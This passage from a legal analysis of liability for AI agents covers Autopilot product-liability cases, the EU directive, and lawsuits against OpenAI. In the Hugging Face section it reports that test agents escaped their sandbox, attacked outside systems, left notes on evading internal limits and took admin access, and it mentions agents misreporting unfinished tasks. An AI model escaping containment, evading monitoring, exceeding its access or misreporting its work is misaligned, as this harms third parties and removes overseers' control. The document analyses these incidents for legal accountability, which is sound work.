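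The consumer expectations test may be unavailable for complicated products. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), decided by the California Court of Appeal, Harcourt had left her key fob in a Tesla she had owned for four days. Her two-year-old son climbed in and started the car, which hit her. She had given up the other test before trial, and she lost on this one. According to a summary by Notice Registry, the judges thought ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about such an unusual event in such a complex car. An agent vendor could likewise argue that ordinary customers have no idea how safe an agent should be, but that argument is weak if the vendor has told them how safe it is. A claimant would still be wise to use both tests.

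### Whether an AI agent is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US case law, defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Under this definition, software may or may not count as a product.

The leading ruling on an AI app is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), in which a mother alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google for allegedly supplying a component, the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so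 no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Conway's distinction should favour claimants in agent cases, because it is hard to describe deleting a database as expression, whereas most of what a chatbot does is produce words. Her ruling on Google also suggests that a developer could be liable for a defective model inside another vendor's agent, at least if the developer took a substantial part in integrating the model.

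Benavides and Harcourt are less useful for deciding whether an AI agent is a product, because both concerned cars, which are plainly products, and the software came with them. No US appeals court appears to have decided the question for an agent that customers reach over the internet, so a vendor of a hosted business agent can still plausibly argue that it sells a service. More rulings are likely, because Florida's attorney general is already bringing product claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

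### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, describes the crash that followed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

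The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no audible alert and did not apply the emergency brake.

The claimants' experts made three criticisms of the design. First, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on a two-lane country road. Second, Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months it had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he often restored it by pulling over and shifting into Park and then Drive. Third, the car neither braked nor sounded an alarm for the obstacles it had detected.

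The experts could also point to alternatives. Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, a practice called geofencing. One expert suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three lockouts.

### How the marketing reached the jury

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Tesla had also released a video with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

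Despite this evidence, Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and the two victims had not relied on anything Tesla told McGee. There was also no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims, and he did not think they had influenced his purchase.

But the same evidence supported the warning claim. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Whether that danger was obvious depended on what a reasonable person would think, so it didn't matter whether McGee himself had heard Musk. After so many confident statements from the company, a jury could find that the danger was not obvious.

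This makes product liability especially useful against overstated safety claims. If a court followed Bloom's reasoning, a stranger injured by an agent could use the vendor's marketing as evidence without having read it or showing that the agent's user had.

Bloom's analysis of Tesla's warnings is equally relevant to agents. Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of injury or death, so she considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention these risks, and its wording appeared clear. McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a warning claim, but an expert testified that the manual was hard to reach through the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the issue to the jury. An agent's prompt that reads only "Allow this command?" also fails to mention the risk, while "This will permanently delete 4,000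 customer records" is much closer to an adequate warning.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on, that he knew the car would not stop at stop signs, and that he would have avoided the crash if he had watched the road. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

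Tesla also defended the design. More than 70 car models had similar systems at the time, and only the Cadillac system, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel, used geofencing. Emergency braking in 2019 responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane. According to Tesla, the car had detected the Tahoe through a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps other accidents. Tesla warned that the verdict would discourage carmakers from adding safety features that a few reckless drivers might abuse.

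Tesla's argument about braking is strong, because a design that no carmaker could yet build safely is not a reasonable alternative. Its answer on driver monitoring is less convincing. Locking out an inattentive driver for longer required no new sensors, and the company already had a record of McGee's lockouts. One of the claimants' experts thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall, had they been in place, would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot before the day of the crash. It is uncertain whether any of these changes would have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone, and the same expert conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

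### The verdict and what followed

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the claimants.

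Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict, because they are meant to punish grave wrongdoing and the jury decided the case under strict liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that punitive damages are unavailable when a maker met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, and was less at fault than someone else. In Tesla v. Banner (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, which Tesla considers materially identical to this one.

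| Outcome of the appeal | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of the losses | $170 million |
| Punitive damages capped at the same amount as Tesla's share | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | Nothing |

The victims were also in an unusually strong legal position because they were not driving. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. A business that was supposed to supervise its AI agent is more like McGee, the driver, than like the victims.

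Drivers may do better with a fraud claim. One California case concerned a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver and badly injuring his brother. Judge Vince Chhabria let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, finding the name "Autopilot" misleading and some of Musk's statements specific enough to sue over. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Customers with only financial complaints have had less success suing as a group. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, undid a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported.

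### California's case against the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the same marketing. It did not have to link the marketing to any crash. After a five-day hearing in 2025, administrative law judge Juliet Cox agreed with the DMV. She wrote that the name "Autopilot" "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

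Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that the company had done enough to keep its licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

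Tesla had used the name for a decade, but the threat of losing a month's sales in a large market made it change its marketing within about two months of the decision. The DMV only required Tesla to change how it described the system, which did not make the cars safer, except perhaps by making drivers trust the system less. Agent vendors don't need a comparable state licence to sell their products, so a regulator would usually have to rely on penalties or an injunction.

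### What carries over to agents

The strongest parallel between Autopilot and AI agents is their reliance on a human supervisor. Tesla told drivers to stay ready to take over, but promoted a system that made this seem unnecessary. Agent vendors' marketing often conflicts with their terms on user oversight in the same way. Bloom's ruling suggests that such terms do not decide a product liability claim, because a maker must allow for foreseeable carelessness, including carelessness that its own design encourages.

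Supervising an agent may be even less realistic than supervising a car. McGee had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. The Cursor agent described earlier erased a database in nine seconds, and customers buy agents partly so that nobody has to watch them work.

Usage records could also hurt an agent vendor as they hurt Tesla. Suppose the hypothetical vendor's logs show that one employee approved 500 risky actions in a row, each in under a second. The vendor would then have good evidence that its approval step is not working for this person. It could slow the prompts, require a second approver or suspend deletions. If it did nothing and the next approval destroyed safety records, a claimant could compare the employee to McGee and his 23 lockouts.

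A product's name also affects what users expect, though less predictably. NHTSA contrasted "Autopilot" with more cautious terms such as "assist". McGee told lawyers that he thought of the system as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes. Microsoft uses that word for its AI products, and many people would consider it modest. A name like "Autonomous Engineer" or "SafeAgent" would create higher expectations, and the vendor would need to design the product to meet them.

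The biggest difference is the kind of harm. Nearly all the damages in Benavides were punitive or compensated for death and pain, whereas most agent failures cause a loss of data or money. The economic loss rule and the liability cap would therefore be obstacles to the hypothetical customer's product claim, as they would be to its negligence claim. Benavides is a much better guide for agents that control vehicles, machinery or medical equipment, or for cases like that of the tenant injured after an agent deleted elevator inspection records.

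### The EU's new directive

The EU has settled by statute several questions that US courts still dispute. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. If a vendor substantially changes an existing agent after that date, for example by giving it a much more capable model, the new rules would probably apply to the changed version.

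The directive expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an agent contains a defective model, the model's developer can be liable alongside the agent's vendor, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either.

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, including its labelling and instructions, as well as its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Advertising an approval step would probably count against the maker of an agent that acts without approval. EU lawmakers add in the recitals, which guide the directive's interpretation, that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise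 defective product safe. Tesla's argument that it had warned the driver would carry less weight under the directive.

Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This could matter for companies such as CrowdStrike that sell guardrails for other companies' agents. But a guardrail that misses one attack is not automatically defective, since the test is still whether it provides the safety people are entitled to expect.

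The defences are narrow. A vendor is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would rarely help with prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker who exploited a weakness in its product, and it cannot cap its liability to the injured person by contract. It may owe less if the injured person was also at fault.

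Claimants also get help with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't disclose them, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

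The disclosure rule achieves much of what Yao proposed for missing agent logs. US courts can sometimes reach a similar result without a statute. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without access to the underlying data.

These rules are generous to claimants, but they cover only some kinds of loss.

| What the agent does | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
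|---|---|
| Moves a warehouse robot into a worker | Yes, for the injury |
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| Makes an unauthorised payment from a consumer's account | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Reveals someone's private messages | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| Deletes a company's production database | No |

The hypothetical customer could not recover under the directive, which covers only claims by natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier for businesses as well as individuals, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A European company that loses $2 million of data to an agent must therefore rely mainly on its contract and on national law.

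## Suits and investigations over AI developers' safety claims

At least ten US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and the FTC demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The states rely mainly on their own laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, which resemble Section 5. They have yet to prove most of their allegations about OpenAI's conduct. Nine of the ten suits are mainly about the chatbot ChatGPT, while California's is about agents and arose from an attack by OpenAI's own test agents.

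### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that stop its released products from attempting such attacks, and relied on a closed-off test environment to contain the agents. The agents got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

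OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident, so the main dispute is whether it should have foreseen the attack and whether it misled people about its testing.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI on August 3, citing press reports of several warning signs. One agent had allegedly left notes on how other agents could escape the company's internal limits. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems were disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once. If these reports are right, OpenAI will find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable, just as the engineers' warnings hurt Nomad.

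The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them responsibly. But developers use such tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, so a long halt could leave customers with agents whose dangerous abilities nobody had measured. Running the tests on machines with no internet connection would probably keep most of the benefit.

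Later that month, Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further by announcing a subpoena and an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### Hacking law and the problem of intent

A person who breaks into a company's computers usually commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The company can also sue, typically if it lost at least $5,000. But the access must be intentional, and Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified to the Senate that this requirement fits AI agents badly.

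The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to prove intent. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to find the intent among OpenAI's staff. They did set the agents to attack something, but apparently meant only targets inside the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. But an agent's goal does not count as a person's intent.

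Repeated incidents would weaken a developer's position, because courts in civil cases often treat people as intending a result if they knew it was substantially certain to follow. A company that reruns a test after its agents have escaped dozens of times looks much worse than one surprised by a first escape. Even so, knowing that some agent may break into some computer is closer to recklessness than to intending to enter Hugging Face's systems. Under California's AB 316, the claimant must still prove intent where the law requires it.

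Consumer protection law largely avoids this problem because a state does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The state does need a business practice or public statement to challenge, which is why OpenAI's descriptions of its own testing became part of California's case.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in August. His office announced a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and Bonta sued on November 16.

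In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used sandboxes strong enough to stop the models from breaking out and causing real damage. The sandbox claim is close to an architecture claim, while the oversight claims are process claims, which are true only if someone was watching.

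The exact wording of OpenAI's claims will matter a lot. If OpenAI wrote that it designs its sandboxes to prevent escapes, it could argue that the statement was true even though some agents escaped. It couldn't argue this if it wrote that the sandboxes prevent escapes. A promise of constant oversight looks harder to defend with either wording, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

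California also alleges that OpenAI knew the models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the state proves this, a judge can consider it when setting the penalty.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How bad this is depends on what counts as a loss of control and on how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents in 100 tests would mean the sandboxes barely worked, while 80 in a million would be a failure rate of 0.008%. The rate would matter much less if OpenAI had told the public that its agents could not escape their sandboxes, because even one escape would contradict that claim.

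*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the other alleged incidents, which involved the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

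The state makes claims under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, and under its public nuisance law. The nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a town's air.

California wants a court order to stop the practices and remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return of money that people and organisations lost. According to Stanciuc, the state also wants OpenAI to give up its gains.

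The size of the penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, and both OpenAI companies named in the suit are responsible, the total is $400,000. If each misleading message that reached a Californian is a violation, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion for one million messages. OpenAI may face larger penalties for its public statements than for the attacks. California has won large penalties by counting messages. In 2022, its Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

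An injunction could improve safety more than either sum if it were specific enough to enforce. The LabMD decision suggests that a federal court would find an order to "test agents responsibly" too vague. An order never to run attack tests on machines that can reach the internet would be much clearer.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Smalley, the company also pointed to its technical report, an independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, and stronger safeguards on its research systems. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

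OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

The argument is weaker as a legal defence. A deception case depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests, and other companies' failures don't make a false statement true. Courts can also find a whole industry careless, as Hand did in the case of the tugs without radios. And if every major lab knows that agents escape from tests, OpenAI can hardly argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

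The argument is stronger on reasonable care. If several competent companies failed to contain their agents, California may struggle to identify a feasible sandbox that would have worked. The state's better argument is that a company that cannot be sure of containing its agents can still monitor the test and shut it down during an attack that lasts two and a half days.

### What changes when an agent is not on sale

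The agents that attacked Hugging Face were versions that OpenAI was testing internally, not a product that any customer had bought or switched on. This affects some legal theories much more than others.

OpenAI could argue that nobody chose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models, so its statements about testing did not affect any purchase. A useful California precedent is Kasky v. Nike (2002), in which the state's highest court let a private claimant sue over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated a company's factual statements about its own operations as commercial speech when they were made to help sell its products. The parties later settled. The comparison is imperfect because Nike's customers wore shoes from those factories, while OpenAI's customers were not using the experimental models.

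The alleged breach of OpenAI's own systems helps the state here. Many customers trust OpenAI with confidential data. If test agents can reach the system that stores the company's passwords, those customers have a practical reason to care whether OpenAI's sandboxes work.

The incident only partly fits a claim of unfairness. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for these tests and could not have restricted the agents' permissions, so its injury was much harder to avoid than the hypothetical customer's loss. But the federal test concerns injury to consumers, and Hugging Face is a business that suffered an attack, not a buyer of the agents. California's law is broader, although its courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness.

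Public nuisance does not require a sale. OpenAI's tests are in some ways more like a polluting factory than most recent nuisance cases are, because those cases concern the marketing of lawful products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly to keep nuisance law from taking over product cases. That objection is weak when the harm comes from the defendant's own activity. California would still have to show that the tests threatened many people, and OpenAI could reply that the tests harmed a limited number of organisations.

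Hugging Face would have no warranty claim, because OpenAI promised it nothing about these agents. Strict product liability normally applies only after a company has put a product on the market. A negligence claim remains possible, because a cyberattack is a foreseeable result of letting agents built to attack computers reach the internet. But the economic loss rule could limit the damages. In 2019, California's highest court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak sue the gas company in negligence for purely financial losses, even though they had no contract with it.

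| Theory | Must the agent be on sale? | How internal testing affects the case |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | The state must connect statements about testing to customers' decisions |
| Unfairness | No | Victims could not avoid the harm, but may not be consumers |
| Public nuisance | No | Fits better than it does for a lawful product |
| Negligence | No | Duty is plausible, but financial losses may be unrecoverable |
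| Warranty | Yes | No claim for an outsider |
| Strict product liability | Usually | Probably unavailable |

Smaller companies can also become liable before a product goes on sale. If the hypothetical vendor's website claims that it tests every new version of its agent "in a sealed environment", and a test version escapes, a state could cite that claim in a case against the vendor.

### A suit based on the developers' own warnings

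The week before California filed its suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute, the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction, not damages. Naming five developers also avoids the objection OpenAI raised against California.

The groups take almost the opposite approach to Bonta. They accept the developers' public warnings as true and use them as proof that the companies know their systems are dangerous. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems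 and are already causing harm, citing incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The two cases leave developers with a dilemma, because a company that overstates its control over its agents risks a deception claim, while one that admits the limits of that control supplies evidence that it knew of the danger. The second risk seems smaller. Knowing about a danger does not make a business practice unfair unless harms and benefits are also assessed, and a general forecast about the future of AI is weak evidence of whether a particular test or product is safe. Anthropic's warning also helps protect it from shareholder claims that it hid the risk.

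Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as this law has required of private claimants since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed an association of doctors to meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. An advocacy group that spent money responding to AI incidents could make a similar argument, but it would still need to persuade a judge to restrict an entire industry under an unfair competition law.

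### Florida's suit, count by count

On June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit also names chief executive Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it has ten counts and seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI mostly concerns what ChatGPT writes. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, assisted mass shooters and collected children's data. These alleged harms have little in common with an agent deleting a database, but the same legal theories can apply to both.

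| Type of count | What Florida has to show | Fit with an agent that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Misleading marketing, or practices that injure consumers unfairly | Good, especially for a false "cannot" claim |
| Negligence, including gross negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused harm | Good if a cheap safeguard was missing |
| Strict product liability | A defective product | Depends on whether a court treats the agent as a product |
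| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A statement that OpenAI knew was false | Good only if internal tests contradicted the claim |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with the public | Poor for one customer's loss, better for attacks on outsiders |

NBC Palm Springs (2026) lists gross negligence among the counts. Negligence, whether ordinary or gross, is an awkward basis for a suit by a state, since the right to compensation for an injury usually belongs to the injured person. Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because this count targets a lawful product, it faces the objection that succeeded in Oklahoma.

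Florida's deception count already covers agent marketing. The state quotes a July 2025 OpenAI post about ChatGPT agent, which could plan and book trips, rearrange meetings and update spreadsheets with financial data. It also quotes the claim that, on realistic data science tasks, the agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin". OpenAI would need matching test results under the FTC's approach, because this is a factual claim about performance.

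The state also objects that several ChatGPT advertisements, including one that showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, did not mention that it makes mistakes. This omission would matter more for an agent, because a person can check a chatbot's answer about a crop disease before acting on it, but may not discover an agent's mistake until after paying for the pesticide it ordered.

Some of Florida's evidence would be weak in a suit over an AI agent. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers to questions about the news. That figure covers several assistants and does not measure how often an agent books the wrong flight or skips an approval step. A state suing over an agent would need tests of that agent's actions, just as Workado needed tests on ordinary writing.

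The claims against Altman could worry executives at smaller vendors. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into production and took part in the deceptive conduct. If the hypothetical vendor's chief executive approved the "cannot delete" claim after reading an engineer's report that it was false, a state could make similar claims against that executive.

### Eight more states

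On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed eight separate cases in their own courts, though the cases share lawyers and long identical passages. Judges in different states could therefore disagree about the same advertisement. An early loss in one case would not end the others, and OpenAI would have to defend all of them.

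The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also allege that it falsely called its products trustworthy and reliable, released models without enough testing, and collected children's data without proper consent. They argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status, its age ratings, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

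Several of these allegations would fit an agent vendor with few changes. The states point out that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's guardrails. In an agent, the same weakness could lead to an unauthorised payment or deletion, which is usually easier to prove than a conversation's effect on someone's mental health. Claims about rushed testing would also apply, because a vendor's release records show which tests it ran and when. A pledge to spend a stated share of resources on safety would be as easy to check at an agent company as at OpenAI.

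Other allegations apply mostly to chatbots. The states say OpenAI designed some models to flatter users and imitate human emotion, which made users dependent on them. A business agent that updates inventory has little opportunity to do this. The closest equivalent might be an agent that reports an unfinished task as complete to please its user.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents, which makes its suit the closest of the eight to California's. The other states' argument has a gap, because an attack by experimental agents with their filters off does not prove that the ChatGPT on sale was unsafe. The attack is better evidence about how carefully OpenAI manages risk in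 general.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It is true that no system can be perfect, but this helps OpenAI only if its advertising gave customers the same impression. The states are following a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta, so OpenAI faces a serious financial threat. British Columbia had also sued the company in September.

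### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC could bring a single case covering customers in every state. At the end of September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had begun an investigation earlier in the year. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed to CBS News that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers.

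The FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to the summary of Curi's source in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make senior executives testify about their products. These details come from one unnamed person. A demand for documents is not an accusation that a company broke the law.

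For a deception case, the FTC would need both the companies' marketing and their engineering records. As in the Zoom case, it could compare the two, for example by checking a claim about a sandbox against incident reports, or a published success rate against the underlying tests. It could also check when each company learned of a problem and whether the marketing changed afterwards.

Executives' testimony could affect whether the FTC can win refunds, since Section 19 requires the agency to show more than a false claim. Evidence that an executive received regular reports of escaped agents but kept approving claims of "constant oversight" would help the FTC meet that standard.

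METR's inclusion is more surprising, because it evaluates other companies' models and sells no agent. The FTC can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, so METR may be a witness rather than a suspect. Section 5 also covers few non-profits, which would make a case against METR difficult. Its reports could still be important evidence, especially if a developer quoted only the favourable parts in its marketing. Evaluators may write less frankly if they expect regulators to collect their working notes.

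Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, believes companies are responsible for what their agents do. This is compatible with his dissent in Rytr, where he objected to blaming a toolmaker for what its customers might do. OpenAI cannot blame a customer for the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer directed it.

His principle is less helpful when two companies are involved. Suppose the hypothetical customer's agent sends thousands of false invoices to the customer's clients. Both the vendor that designed the agent and the customer that deployed it could plausibly be "the company". Under deception law, the customer would have trouble denying responsibility for invoices sent in its name, even if the vendor's guardrail had failed. The vendor would be separately liable for any false promise that its agent could not send an invoice without approval.

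## How liability changes what a vendor spends on safety

The lawsuits described so far seek money or court orders over past events. The threat of such suits can also prevent harm if a vendor would pay more in claims than a safeguard would cost. For the hypothetical vendor, a safeguard would cost more than the claims, because the cap in its contracts removes almost everything it would owe.

### Shavell's model

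Shavell (2008) summarised the standard economic model in *Liability for Accidents*. A company spends x on care. An accident that costs h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimises this sum. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident. Its costs are also x + p(x)h, so the cheapest choice for the company is the best one for society. Under negligence the company pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the level that is best for society, the company will meet it, because that costs less than paying for accidents.

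Negligence requires more work from courts, which have to determine how much care was best and how much the company took. A company that has taken enough care owes nothing for the accidents that remain, so it has no reason to sell less of a risky product. Negligence also has little effect on efforts that courts find hard to judge, and Shavell gives research and development as an example.

### What the approval gate is worth to the vendor

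The approval gate costs the hypothetical vendor $400,000 a year and avoids $1.8 million of expected loss, but most of that benefit goes to customers. The vendor expects one deletion a year and owes at most $60,000 for it. Since the gate prevents 90% of deletions, it saves the vendor at most $54,000 a year in payouts. The vendor would be at least $346,000 a year worse off with the gate, so it does not build one.

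If the vendor had to pay for losses in full, the gate could save it up to $1.8 million. The gate would be worth building if the chance of having to pay were above $400,000 ÷ $1.8 million, or about 22%. In a negligence case the threshold is slightly lower, at 20%, because a vendor with the gate would also owe nothing for the deletions that still got through.

| What the vendor pays after a $2 million loss | Yearly saving from the gate | Does it build the gate? |
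|---|---|---|
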